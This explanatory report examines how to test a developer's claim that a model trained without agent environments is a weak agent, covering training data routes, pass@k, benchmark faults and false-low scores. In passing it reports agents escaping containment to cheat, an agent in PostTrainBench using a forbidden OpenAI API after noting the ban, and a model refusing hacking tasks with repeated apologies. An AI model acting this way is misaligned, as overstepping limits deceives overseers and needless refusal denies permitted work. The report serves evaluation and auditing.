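# Testing whether a model trained without agent environments is really a weak agent

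## What "trained without agent environments" and "weak agent" mean

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task by taking actions. It runs a command or opens a web page, receives the result, and acts again, often dozens of times. Companies that want good agents train their models in agent environments, such as a shell or a browser, where the model can act and respond to the results. A developer can instead train a model on mathematics, science or code without any agent environments, hoping it will reason well but be poor at working on its own.

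Suppose a developer tells a regulator that its reasoning model is a weak agent because it never trained in an agent environment. Someone has to check that claim, and both of its terms are ambiguous. "Never trained in an agent environment" fits several quite different training histories, and a test can confirm that a model is a "weak agent" in one sense without settling the others. Most of the evidence is also indirect, because it comes from coding tasks and from research on which base model to build on, rather than from audits of models that someone deliberately kept out of agent environments.

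### Why anyone wants such a model

The fullest argument for capable AI that does not act is *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio, with Cohen and other colleagues. They argue that the gravest dangers of AI come with autonomy, because a system that pursues almost any goal has reason to preserve itself and gather power. They propose a "Scientist AI", which explains observations and attaches probabilities to answers but pursues no goals. It would help human scientists, support research on safer AI, and serve as a guardrail by estimating how likely another system's proposed action is to cause harm. The worry has since become less hypothetical. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio points to recent incidents in which agents escaped their containment to cheat on tasks and launched cyberattacks.

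Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) formalize the proposal in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They describe a predictor whose training depends only on a fixed dataset and a prior, so the effects of its answers on the world never feed back as reward. Under stated assumptions, they prove that such training has only a small chance of producing a dangerous predictor. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to build the system, and LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars. There is no product to audit yet. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November 2026.

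In this work, "non-agentic" means that the model has no goals of its own, not that it would be a weak agent. How well it would work inside someone else's agent depends on its skill, and Bengio and colleagues state that their guarantees do not preclude using the predictor as part of an agentic system. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) lists agentic extensions among the organisation's current research. A model that can accurately predict what a competent agent would do next already supplies much of what an agent program needs from a model. A developer who wants the model to be a weak agent, and not just to lack goals, has to argue and test for that weakness separately.

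### From pretraining to an agent run

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large amount of text. Towards the end, the developer usually switches to a smaller, selected mixture of data, which is called mid-training. The result is a base model, which can continue text but does not yet follow instructions dependably. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, a reasoner or an agent. It includes fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model makes its own attempts and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

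A model can train extensively on records of agent runs and still count as a base model. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes how its team trained a model in five stages, all before post-training. The first stage uses general text, and the second uses a higher-quality mixture that includes questions with answers and instruction-following examples. The third adds records of agent runs. The fourth and fifth continue with such records while extending the length of text the model trains on from 32,000 tokens to 256,000. *APTBench* (Qin, Xi and colleagues, 2025) reports a growing trend of putting agent-specific data into pretraining. A promise that covers only post-training therefore doesn't rule out substantial training on agent runs beforehand.

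A model running as an agent only writes text. A scaffold, the program around the model, picks the action out of that text, executes it in the environment and returns the output to the model. *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI's page on a coding benchmark that the research institute runs, describes a simple scaffold that loops, with the model taking one action and then receiving any output. The model has one tool for shell commands and others for editing files.

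OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces a bug report about SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. The function `kernS` crashes on the expression `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the variable `kern` has no value yet. In one possible run of the loop, the scaffold gives the model the bug report and a shell. The model writes that it should first locate the function, then issues a search command. The scaffold runs the command and returns a file name and a line number. The model prints that part of the file, finds a path through the function on which `kern` never gets a value, and writes an edit. It reruns the failing expression, gets an answer instead of a crash, and submits the edit.

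A trajectory is the full record of such a run, including its thoughts, actions and outputs. This one requires little deep reasoning, but the model has to follow a format the scaffold can read, use the outputs it gets back, and stop at the right moment. A strong reasoner without practice could fail at any of these.

### How much the training left out

Agent-free training deliberately includes no practice in agent environments. The term doesn't cover what text the model was trained on, so a developer has to state that each time.

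In the loosest sense, "trained without agent environments" means that the model had no reinforcement learning in such environments. The developer may still have fine-tuned it on thousands of trajectories from other models. A stricter sense excludes agent trajectories from all of post-training, but allows them in mid-training, as in the five-stage model just described. Only the strictest sense excludes them from all training data, including pretraining data.

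That last promise is hard to keep and harder to verify, because ordinary text contains much that looks like an agent run. Qin and colleagues designed a format for running base models as agents that resembles the structured text and shell logs common in pretraining data. APTBench treats a code repository's README file, with its installation commands in order, as the record of a run that a human would follow. Whether a README counts as a trajectory depends on the definition, so the developer has to state which definition it used.

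Reinforcement learning is compatible with all these versions. A model can practise on mathematics problems, writing one long answer to each and earning a reward when the result is right, without acting on anything. But once the model can use a tool, for example by running Python code partway through its answer and reading the output before it continues, it is in an agent environment, though a small one. A developer that trained its model with a code interpreter and calls it agent-free is using the term too loosely.

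### What "weak" leaves open

The easiest claim to test is that the model is weak as shipped. An auditor gives the unmodified model a standard set of tasks and counts how many it completes.

A much stronger claim is that the model stays weak under the best prompting and scaffolding anyone can devise. Scaffolding can make a large difference. OpenAI reports that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, a set of coding tasks, ranged from 2.7% with an early scaffold built on document retrieval to 28.3% with a scaffold called CodeR. Epoch AI also found that scores rose significantly in February 2026, after it overhauled its scaffold, environments and token limits. Someone who had tested GPT-4 only with the early scaffold would have measured its score correctly but underestimated what the model could do. Researchers call the work of bringing out a model's best performance elicitation. Skill that appears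 only after elicitation, or after a little training, is latent agentic capability.

The strongest claim is that the model stays weak even after a small amount of further training, such as fine-tuning on a modest number of trajectories. One way to quantify "small" is to measure how much agent training data the model needs to reach a stated agent score. A developer could then claim that its model needs at least a certain number of trajectories to reach, say, 30% on a given benchmark, and an outsider could try to refute that.

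A model that is weak even after further training and with the best scaffold is also weak in the two milder senses, as shipped and with the best scaffold alone. The reverse does not hold. Anyone can determine whether a model is weak as shipped by running it. The two stronger claims cover every prompt, scaffold or training recipe within some budget, so a single success by an outsider refutes them, while repeated failures only make them more plausible.

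General test scores can't substitute for any of this, because they don't reliably show how good an agent a model is. Qin and colleagues compared base models' scores on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, with the scores of their instruction-tuned versions on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Six models had nearly the same MMLU score, between 86 and 88, but their SWE-bench Verified scores spanned 30 points. The sample is small, and each developer's post-training affects the agent score. Still, the result gives some encouragement to developers who train without agent environments, since a model can evidently be knowledgeable without being a strong agent.

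Which claim matters depends on whom the developer is worried about. Ordinary users of a chat product won't build a scaffold and can't change the weights (the numbers set inside the model by training), so weakness as shipped is roughly what counts, as long as the developer doesn't add tools later. Skilled users with programming access can write their own scaffold, put worked examples into the prompt and run the model hundreds of times. For them, the developer needs to show that the model is weak even with the best prompting and scaffolding. People who hold the weights, because the developer published them or because they stole them, can do all that and also train the model further. Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service are closer to this last group than to ordinary users, even though they never see the weights. If a developer is about to publish its weights, a single benchmark run of the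 model as shipped doesn't test what people who hold the weights could get the model to do.

### Counting successes over repeated attempts

Models answer with some randomness, so the same model may fail a task three times and solve it on the fourth. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. The obvious way to measure it, making k attempts and noting whether any worked, gives a noisy result. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, use a steadier method. They make n attempts at each task, with n at least as large as k, count the c attempts that succeed, and compute

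pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain nothing but failures. Taking it away from 1 leaves the share of groups with at least one success, and the average over all tasks is the benchmark score.

If a model succeeds once in 8 attempts, the formula gives a pass@1 of 1 − 7/8, or 12.5%. For k = 4, 35 of the 70 possible groups of attempts miss the success, so pass@4 is 50%. For k = 8, the only possible group contains the success, so pass@8 is 100%. Using the 12.5% success rate to compute 1 − (1 − 0.125)^k instead gives 41% for k = 4 and 66% for k = 8. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased downwards, so it can understate a capability that an evaluator has to rule out.

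If a model fails all eight attempts at a task, every one of these figures is zero, but that does not prove the model can't solve the task. A model that solves a task 31% of the time will still fail eight times in a row about one time in twenty. The average over hundreds of tasks is much more reliable than the result for any single task.

The choice of k should also depend on the threat. Chen and colleagues point out that pass@k amounts to letting an oracle that knows the tests pick the best of k attempts. Their Codex model solved 28.8% of short programming problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100. A user who can easily check results, as when a program either runs or crashes, gets the higher rate, while one who cannot tell a good result from a bad one gets something close to the lower rate. For one of their smaller models, the best sampling temperature, which controls how varied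 the outputs are, was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100, so an auditor who reuses the single-attempt setting may understate what the model can do with many attempts.

A high pass@k also doesn't show that a model is reliable. Using a scaffold adapted to base models, Qin and colleagues found that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base solved 7.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks when given one attempt and 24.2% when given eight, but it solved no task in all eight attempts.

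### The benchmark behind most of the evidence

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 coding tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024 with the makers of the original SWE-bench. Each task comes from a resolved issue in one of 12 open-source Python repositories. The model gets the issue text and the code from before the fix, but it never sees the tests. To solve the task, its change must pass tests that failed before the original fix, without breaking tests that already passed. For the SymPy bug, the new test checks that `kernS` returns the right expression.

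Professional developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original benchmark and rejected 68.3% of them to arrive at the 500. Most of the 500 are short. The reviewers estimated that 196 would take an experienced engineer under fifteen minutes and that only 45 would take over an hour. The benchmark is therefore useful for identifying models that fail at small jobs, but passing it shows little about a model's ability to do work that takes days.

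OpenAI stopped using the benchmark in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct work. For example, one set of tests imports a function by a name that the issue never mentions. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things nobody had asked for, such as fixes for two further bugs that the original programmer had made at the same time. These percentages apply only to the 138 audited tasks, as the audit did not cover the benchmark's other 362. The faulty tasks number about 82, or 16% of all 500.

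The second fault is contamination, meaning that the answers were in the models' training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three models from three companies, and all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number.

These faults bias scores in opposite directions. Bad tests reject correct solutions, which makes a model look weaker than it is. They distort scores most near the top of the scale, where the best reported score was 80.9%, and matter less when comparing models that solve a tenth or a third of the tasks. Contamination makes a model look stronger. A model that has memorised a fix still has to find the file, make the edit and submit, but it can skip the diagnosis, so an agent-free model pretrained on all of GitHub may owe part of its score to memorised fixes. Contamination does not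 cancel out when an auditor compares models, because their training data differ.

Research on base models uses two other benchmarks alongside it. In Terminal-Bench, a model has to complete tasks that take sustained work at a command line. In BrowseComp-Plus, the model has to answer research questions by searching through documents over many steps.

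## How agentic skill gets into a model that never trained in an agent environment

A model can become a working agent without acting in an environment itself. *ZGCM-1* (2026), from the ZGCM Team at Zhongguancun Academy, describes a 7-billion-parameter model that the team trained from scratch. Its mid-training and fine-tuning included recorded agent runs, but its reinforcement learning covered only mathematics, code and general tasks. The published scores are for the fine-tuned version, before reinforcement learning. Although that version had only learned to imitate recorded runs, it scored 63.1% on WebWalkerQA and 19.4% on BrowseComp, two tests of web research.

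The team put those records in on purpose because it wanted an agent. A developer who wants to avoid the same result has to watch for four sources of agentic skill: ordinary web text, agent runs mixed into pretraining or mid-training, the outputs of an agent-trained teacher, and single-turn problems whose skills carry over to agent tasks.

### Ordinary web text

Web text includes bug reports and the discussion beneath them, tutorials that show shell sessions, build logs, and some agent runs that researchers have published. Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) write in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, an account of mid-training at NVIDIA, that pretraining corpora usually contain almost no agent runs.

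From the rest, a model can learn what error messages look like and what kind of fix tends to follow a given error, but much less about how anyone got from the error to the fix. *daVinci-Dev* (2026), a study of mid-training for coding agents, makes this point about pull requests, the code changes that programmers submit to a project. A pull request shows which files changed, but not how the programmer found those files, what they read before editing, or how test results changed the plan. For the SymPy bug, the pull request would contain the repaired `kernS` but not the search that located it.

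Singhal and colleagues measured how much such material contributes. They mid-trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, once with agent runs in the mixture and once with only natural data such as repositories, pull requests and logs. They then fine-tuned both versions and the original model identically on agent-focused data. On SWE-bench Verified, the original scored 59.7%, the version with only natural data 60.5%, and the version with agent runs 63.5%. On Terminal-Bench, a noisier benchmark, natural data alone lowered the score from 22.9% to 18.5%.

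The heavy fine-tuning in that experiment may hide differences between the starting models. *daVinci-Dev* reports a larger effect with less fine-tuning. It rearranges pull requests so that each example runs from the issue through the relevant files to the edits in order. Mid-training on these examples raised a 72-billion-parameter model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 38.0% to 46.4% after light fine-tuning, but only from 56.6% to 58.2% after stronger fine-tuning. The examples were not raw web text, because another language model had added summaries and expanded terse commit messages. Natural software data seems to prepare a model for agent training more than it replaces that training.

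An auditor can inspect the list of web sources, the dates the developer collected them, and samples of the text. The dates are an easy first check, because text collected before language-model agents existed can't contain their runs. For later text, the auditor can search for known public collections of agent runs. One of these holds runs in the coding scaffold SWE-agent, mostly by Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

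### Agent runs mixed into pretraining or mid-training

Agent runs make up 10% of the tokens in the NVIDIA mixture. The collection holds more than a million runs, with 30 million tool calls, from over ten scaffolds. IQuest Research, the developer of an open model for command-line work, built more than a million executable tasks from code repositories, ran an agent on each, and kept the valid and complete runs for mid-training (*IQuest-Q1*, 2026). Agentic data made up a much smaller share of ZGCM-1's mid-training mixture, rising from 1.5% to 3.3%.

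A model can learn nearly the whole skill this way. *daVinci-Dev* recorded about 74,000 runs of the model GLM-4.6 attempting coding tasks in SWE-agent. Three quarters of the runs ended with failing tests. The paper mid-trained two base models on these runs and tested them without fine-tuning. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 43.7% of SWE-bench Verified, and the 72-billion-parameter model solved 47.1%. Adding the rearranged Python pull requests raised the scores to 49.9% and 54.8%. These scores aren't exactly comparable with others because the paper repaired a few faulty tests in the benchmark. It also reports that its models could work as agents straight from mid-training only when the mixture included real runs, which suggests that the runs taught the models how to act and the pull requests added knowledge of code.

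Both models solved about half of the benchmark without any post-training, so a promise that covered only post-training would have held for both.

The auditor's main evidence is the mixture table, which lists the source and token count of every component. This table may not exist for a model that a developer built on another company's base model. Singhal and colleagues note that technical reports on frontier coding models describe mid-training only at a high level and rarely explain how the developers constructed the data. If the developer can't document what went into the base model, the developer's promise covers only its own training.

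### Outputs of an agent-trained teacher

Distillation means training a student model on the outputs of a teacher model. When those outputs are agent runs, the student gets the same kind of data as in the previous route, usually during fine-tuning. *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes fine-tuning on a teacher's tool-use trajectories as a common first step before reinforcement learning for agents. NVIDIA discloses that its mid-training data includes runs by earlier teacher models, and IQuest Research reports that it used distillation from several specialised teachers to combine their capabilities in one model.

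A student model can still learn agentic skill from a teacher's runs after the teacher's reasoning is removed. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) reports a test of this on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites. A student trained on complete runs succeeded on 41.5% of tasks, and a student trained on the same runs without the reasoning succeeded on 33.6%.

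A developer of a reasoning model is more likely to keep the reasoning and leave out the tool calls. It might collect worked solutions to mathematics problems from a strong commercial model, which is probably a trained agent too. It is much less clear whether training on such text passes on agentic skill.

The usual test cases are the R1-Distill models, which the Chinese company DeepSeek made by training smaller models on reasoning text from its R1 model. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wanted to study these models' tool habits on τ-Bench and τ²-Bench, which simulate customer service with tools, but had to give up because the models succeeded too rarely. *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* (2025) reports a loss of skill after distillation. On Pddl, a benchmark of multi-step planning tasks, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model made 33% progress and its R1-distilled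 version made 1%.

These results are encouraging for a developer who wants a weak agent, but they have a confound. *Can Compressed LLMs Truly Act?* attributes them partly to the teacher, R1, which itself lacked robust agentic training, and partly to the small model's limited capacity, which lets training that favors mathematics crowd out tool use. The results don't show what would happen with a larger student and a teacher that is an excellent agent, which is the case a developer in 2026 has to worry about.

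In *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025) used one 32-billion-parameter teacher to train students of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, either on step-by-step reasoning or on short runs with a search tool and a code interpreter. The students trained on runs matched or beat reasoning-trained students two to four times their size. They state that reasoning distillation doesn't equip a model to interact with an environment, but their main comparison doesn't test this. It measures correct answers to factual and mathematical questions, and the students trained on runs had tools that the others lacked.

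A poor score after reasoning distillation also doesn't mean that a model needs much more training to use tools. In *Agentic-R1* (2025), researchers used a modest amount of extra data to teach an R1-distilled 7-billion-parameter model to choose between reasoning in text and using tools. They think this was enough only because the model had already learned text reasoning and code generation in pretraining, and doubt that so little data could teach a new strategy from scratch. The tasks were also much shorter than a typical agent run.

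Some training text falls between a worked solution and an agent run. In *SpatialOPSD* (2026), a coding agent uses tools to answer questions about images, and an annotator model then rewrites the agent's run as reasoning for a student that has no tools. The annotator is instructed to drop failed calls and abandoned approaches and to quote every value that a tool returned. The student therefore sees which measurements the agent took and how each bore on the answer, but not how the agent recovered from errors. Because the text reads like ordinary reasoning, an auditor who looked only at it would have little reason to suspect that an agent was involved.

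Checking this route means inspecting the prompts the developer sent to each teacher, the tools the teacher had while answering, and its raw outputs before any rewriting.

### Subliminal learning

A teacher may also influence a student through text with no visible connection to what the student learns. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reported this effect, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats the experiment. A teacher model is given a system prompt saying that it loves cats. It then continues sequences of three-digit numbers, and a filter discards any output that contains anything except numbers and separators. A student fine-tuned on the remaining numbers names cats more often when asked for its favorite animal. Cloud and colleagues did not observe the effect when teacher and student had different base models.

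This is only weak evidence that an agent-trained teacher could pass on its skill through mathematics solutions or lists of numbers. In the design above, the teacher got its trait from a few sentences in a prompt, and the student already knew the word "cat" and only became more likely to use it. A forty-step coding task requires many abilities that have to work together, and a student may lack some of them altogether.

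The effect also appears to be fragile. Nief and colleagues worked with small open models and LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. The effect grew and then shrank as they enlarged the add-on, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the prompt. In one setting, training raised the share of replies that mention wolves from 8.9% to 50.4% when the test used the same system prompt as the training, but only to 12.9% when the test used none. This fragility may not apply to every kind of fine-tuning, because Cloud and colleagues had found the effect reliably in OpenAI's models through the company's fine-tuning service, whose methods are not public.

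Within a company, a reasoning model and an agent often start from the same pretrained weights. An auditor should therefore ask whether a teacher and student share a base model and, if they do, treat the teacher's text with more suspicion even when it looks harmless.

### Component skills from single-turn problems

A model can learn skills that an agent needs from single-turn problems that look nothing like an agent run. For example, a model that learns to find which input makes a function crash has practised tracing how each variable gets its value, which is the diagnosis that the SymPy bug required. Other single-turn problems train a model to check a proof for errors, plan a change to a program, or keep track of a file through a series of edits.

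Agent developers treat skill as partly divisible in this way. IQuest Research breaks long agent behavior into "atomic abilities", tests how reliably its model performs each one, and uses the results to choose training data. Kimi-Dev, an open coding model, was trained to find files and to edit them as separate tasks. The ZGCM team found that fine-tuning on agent data alone produced worse agents than mixing in general instruction data, and concluded that agents depend on general step-by-step reasoning and following precise constraints.

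Having the component skills doesn't automatically make a model an agent. *daVinci-Dev* argues that a model also has to learn to coordinate them, using the feedback from each step to shape the next. The R1-Distill models support this, since they reason well on paper but make little progress in multi-step tasks. However, a model can also lack more basic skills. When Kang and colleagues prompted their student models to act as agents before any distillation, most of those below 7 billion parameters failed, often because they wrote code that was wrong or that the scaffold couldn't parse. The 7-billion-parameter model did better. Better general coding skill would remove some of those failures without any agent data.

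For this route, an auditor can list the kinds of problems in the training set and note which parts of an agent's work each one exercises. The auditor should also confirm that the model had no code interpreter while it worked on these problems. But the developer can't filter out the component skills, because they make the model a good reasoner.

### Checking the training record

The check starts with an inventory of every dataset used at every training stage, including the stages behind a base model that came from someone else. For synthetic data, it has to list the model that wrote each example, the prompt, any tools the model had, and the record it worked from. This is feasible, since the ZGCM team registers its pretraining data in source manifests and gives its agentic fine-tuning examples stable identifiers that link them to their source records.

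*TrajLong* (2026) shows why such links are useful. It turned agent trajectories into question-and-answer examples for mid-training, then screened both for overlap with benchmarks. If a trajectory or any example made from it overlapped, it discarded the trajectory and all its examples. An auditor could use the same links to find all the data derived from an agent run, whatever its form.

Next comes a search of the text itself. According to *TrajectoryDB* (2026), a proposal for a database of agent runs, a trajectory records the messages sent to the model, its responses, its tool calls, the results and the state of the running program. Several of these leave recognisable marks:

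- definitions of tools at the start of a document
- structured calls with an identifier, each followed by a result with the same identifier
- a shell command, its output, then another command that depends on that output
- the names and standard instructions of known scaffolds, such as SWE-agent and OpenHands

The auditor should then read a random sample of the documents the search flagged and another of those it did not. The flagged sample shows how many README files and shell tutorials the search picked up by mistake, and the unflagged sample shows roughly how many agent runs it missed.

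Each teacher model needs its own entry stating whether it had agent training and whether it shares a base model with the student. A developer that bought outputs from a commercial model often won't know how that model was made, so it should assume the model had agent training unless it has evidence otherwise.

A behavioral test can help when the records are incomplete. Yang and colleagues compare how two models use tools, such as whether each checks a record after changing it. Their measure of tool choice ignores the tools that every successful run needs. To try the method, they fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on 200 Claude trajectories. Its similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek R1, which had no part in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. The test covers only customer-service tasks, and two models can be similar without one having been trained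 on the other's output. It also needs a model that can complete some tasks, so it is least useful for a model that appears to be a weak agent. Yang and colleagues couldn't apply it to the R1-Distill models.

### What a search misses

Searching the training data for agent formats misses agent data that has been rewritten so that it no longer looks like an agent run. The ZGCM team converted general agent traces into examples that present the situation so far and ask for the next action. *TrajLong*'s examples are question-answer pairs, and *SpatialOPSD*'s read as plain reasoning. Such examples can be identified as agent data only from a record of where they came from.

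Even an accurate search can miss many trajectories. If a corpus held a million of them, like NVIDIA's, and a search found 99%, 10,000 would remain, about a seventh of the number that turned the *daVinci-Dev* base models into working agents. Scattered through trillions of tokens, those 10,000 would have a weaker effect than if they were concentrated in mid-training, but they might still have some effect.

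The record can also be wrong. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests how well AI agents can post-train other models. In one run, the agent noted that it was not allowed to generate training data with OpenAI's API, but hours later, after repeated failures, it did so anyway. A judge model checked each run's code, training scripts and data pipelines for forbidden models and benchmark answers. The study found that benchmark material was harder to detect when it arrived through an intermediate dataset. The ZGCM team already uses agents to process data. A developer that does the same should log every call to an outside model, because the agent's own account of its sources may be incomplete.

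If the inventory is complete and the search finds no agent runs, the developer's description of the training set as free of them stands, but the auditor still doesn't know how well the model performs as an agent. The component skills are all there, and no one has a formula that converts a list of training data into an agent score. Finding agent runs would make the description false, even if the model turned out to be a poor agent, but it wouldn't show how capable the model is either. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) examines a student trained on runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and finds that it inherited the teacher's full vocabulary of actions. Yet the student's successful runs shared 20.4% of the teacher's tool patterns and its failed runs shared 19.3%, so acting like the teacher was only slightly associated with success. In either case, someone still has to run the model on agent tasks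 to measure its skill.

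## Why an unadapted benchmark run can report zero

The most direct way to measure agentic skill is an unadapted run, in which the auditor puts the model in a standard scaffold and gives it the task statement without adapting anything to the model. *Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2026) reports such runs for six base models on SWE-bench Verified, five of which solved no tasks.

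| Base model | Pass@1 of the post-trained version | Pass@1 in an unadapted run |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 80.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 79.0% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron-Ultra-Base | 70.7% | 0.0% |
| Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B-Base | 69.2% | 20.2% |
| Nemotron-Super-Base | 60.5% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron-Nano-Base | 38.8% | 0.0% |

According to Yu and colleagues, many base models can't reliably write the well-formed tool calls that a scaffold needs, so a run breaks down before coding skill can matter. They think Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B-Base did better because it was more familiar with agent-formatted text, and probably not because it was better at coding. It ranked first in the unadapted runs, but its post-trained version ranks only fourth of the six. They report scores for these runs but not how each one failed, so their explanation is partly inference. However, the five models that scored zero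 each completed some tasks when they took over a successful run just before its decisive edit, which supports the explanation.

If familiarity with the format explains Qwen's score, a score clearly above zero is a reason to check the training record for agent runs like those in *daVinci-Dev*. A score of zero doesn't show that the training data was free of them.

Part of the gap between the two columns also reflects skill that post-training adds, rather than latent capability that it reveals. A model that trains on thousands of agent runs learns the tool format, but also how to search a repository and what to do after a failed test. Yu and colleagues cite research suggesting that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more reliable at solutions it could already produce occasionally. That would make the latent share larger, but reinforcement learning is only one part of post-training.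 The two columns also come from different set-ups, since most of the post-trained scores are developers' published results, each with its own training recipe and scaffold. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, the table is compatible with a latent capability anywhere from almost nothing to about 80%.

### How format errors add up

A model can be nearly competent with a scaffold and still score about zero. Suppose the scaffold ends the run at the first action it can't read. If the model writes a valid action with probability v at each step, and a task takes n steps, the run survives with probability v^n. If the model would solve a share s of the tasks when all its actions were valid, then

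expected score = s × v^n

Suppose a model would solve 40% of tasks, with runs of 50 steps. If 90% of its actions are valid, only 0.5% of its runs survive all 50 steps. Its expected score is then 0.2%, or one task in 500, and it has a better than one-in-three chance of scoring exactly 0.0% on the whole benchmark. If 99.9% of its actions are valid, 95% of its runs survive and its expected score is 38%, though its underlying skill is the same. Someone who looked at only five actions from each version would probably see nothing wrong with either.

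The calculation assumes that errors at different steps are independent. In practice they may cluster, because valid actions already in the context serve as examples for later ones. Clustering reduces the number of runs that fail from format errors, even if the average rate of valid actions stays the same. In the extreme case, a model that gets the format entirely right in 90% of its runs and entirely wrong in the rest also averages 90% valid actions, but format errors cause only 10% of its runs to fail. A scaffold can also allow retries, unlike the one in the example. If the model could retry once after each malformed action, and the retry was also valid 90% of the time, a step would fail only 1% of the time and the expected score would be 24%.

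Base models can write valid actions far less than 90% of the time. In a test on eight tasks, Yu and colleagues found that without the start of the reply written for the model, only 27% of replies contained an action the scaffold could read. At that rate, a five-step run with no retries would finish without an unreadable action about 0.14% of the time.

### Failures between the model and its tools

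Malformed actions are one cause of a false low, a score well below what the model could reach with modest changes to the test. Even a trivial error can have this effect. For example, the model may write that it will now search for `kernS` when the scaffold requires a structured tool call. The scaffold then can't run the search, even though it was the right action.

The chat template can cause a similar failure. It uses fixed markers to show a chat-trained model where each turn begins and ends. A base model has no chat template, so Yu and colleagues gave theirs a plain-text transcript that ended with a label for the assistant's next tool call. One model wrote prose instead of an action in 47.9% of its replies. In more than half of those, it then invented the tool's output or the user's next message. It was continuing the transcript, as it had learned to do in pretraining, instead of stopping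 after one turn.

An agent-free reasoning model usually has a chat template from its post-training, but the template may have no place for tool results. The program that fills in the template can also have bugs. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous autonomous capabilities, lists one such bug in its elicitation guidelines, in which the program formats the prompt wrongly and cuts off the task instructions.

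A score can also be misleadingly low because the model has habits that suit a chat product or an exam. A model trained on single-turn problems has practised writing one complete answer and stopping, so it may submit too early. On the SymPy bug, it might edit `kernS` and submit without rerunning the failing expression. Agents with more relevant training do this too. METR examined 152 failed runs by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and found that in 18 of them the main mistake was submitting without enough information, with most of the token budget unused. In one of the easiest tasks, which was to find the word behind a scrambled code, the model ran one search script and then submitted a random guess, "fence".

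A model can also treat the task as a conversation. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 attempts by nine models at hacking puzzles. Three of the models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages. In many of their other messages, they declared the task impossible, asked for more information, or gave the user instructions. Another model refused outright. About 30% of its attempts ran to about 800 messages, including prompts and tool outputs. Nearly all of the model's own messages in those attempts were apologies for not complying, which it usually submitted as its answer. The institute concluded that it couldn't say whether this model could solve those tasks, because the model had never tried.

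Repeated actions use up a run less noticeably. The model issues the same command, or a slight variation, until it reaches its token limit. It then gets the same score as a model that worked through the problem and got it wrong.

Length limits matter both for each reply and for the run as a whole. When Yu and colleagues doubled the cap on a base model's replies from 512 to 1,024 tokens, the share of readable actions rose from 68% to 80%, because the shorter cap had cut off some commands partway. Reasoning models are especially at risk because they may reach the limit before they get to the action. Over a long run, the transcript can also outgrow the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. METR's GPT-4o scaffold handled this by keeping the task instructions and the first and latest actions and removing the middle of the transcript. A model can then lose information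 it still needs. For example, it might find a line number at step 12 and have to search for it again at step 40.

### Reasoning about the environment instead of acting in it

A model can get the format right and have plenty of tokens left, yet still fail because it imagines how the environment would respond instead of acting and observing the result. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) call this overthinking in *The Danger of Overthinking*. They looked for it in 4,018 SWE-bench Verified trajectories from 19 models run in a standard scaffold.

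Sometimes the model wrote longer and longer plans and carried out little of them. Sometimes it issued a chain of dependent actions in one message without waiting for the first result. On the SymPy bug, that would mean searching for `kernS`, editing the line where the model expects to find it, and running a test before the search has returned anything. In other runs the model stopped because it had predicted the outcome, without checking the prediction.

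Cuadron and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet score each trajectory for overthinking from 0 to 10, without telling it whether the fix had worked. Four experts scored 20 of the trajectories by hand, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's. Reasoning models' overthinking scores were nearly three times as high as other models', and higher scores were associated with fewer solved tasks.

That correlation doesn't show that overthinking caused the failures, since a model may plan more when a run is already going badly. More reasoning isn't harmful in itself either. OpenAI's o1 solved 29.1% of tasks at its high reasoning setting and 21.0% at its low one. Cuadron and colleagues recovered most of that difference without any training by making two attempts at the low setting and keeping the one with the lower overthinking score. This solved 27.3% of tasks and cost $800, compared with $1,400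 for the high setting.

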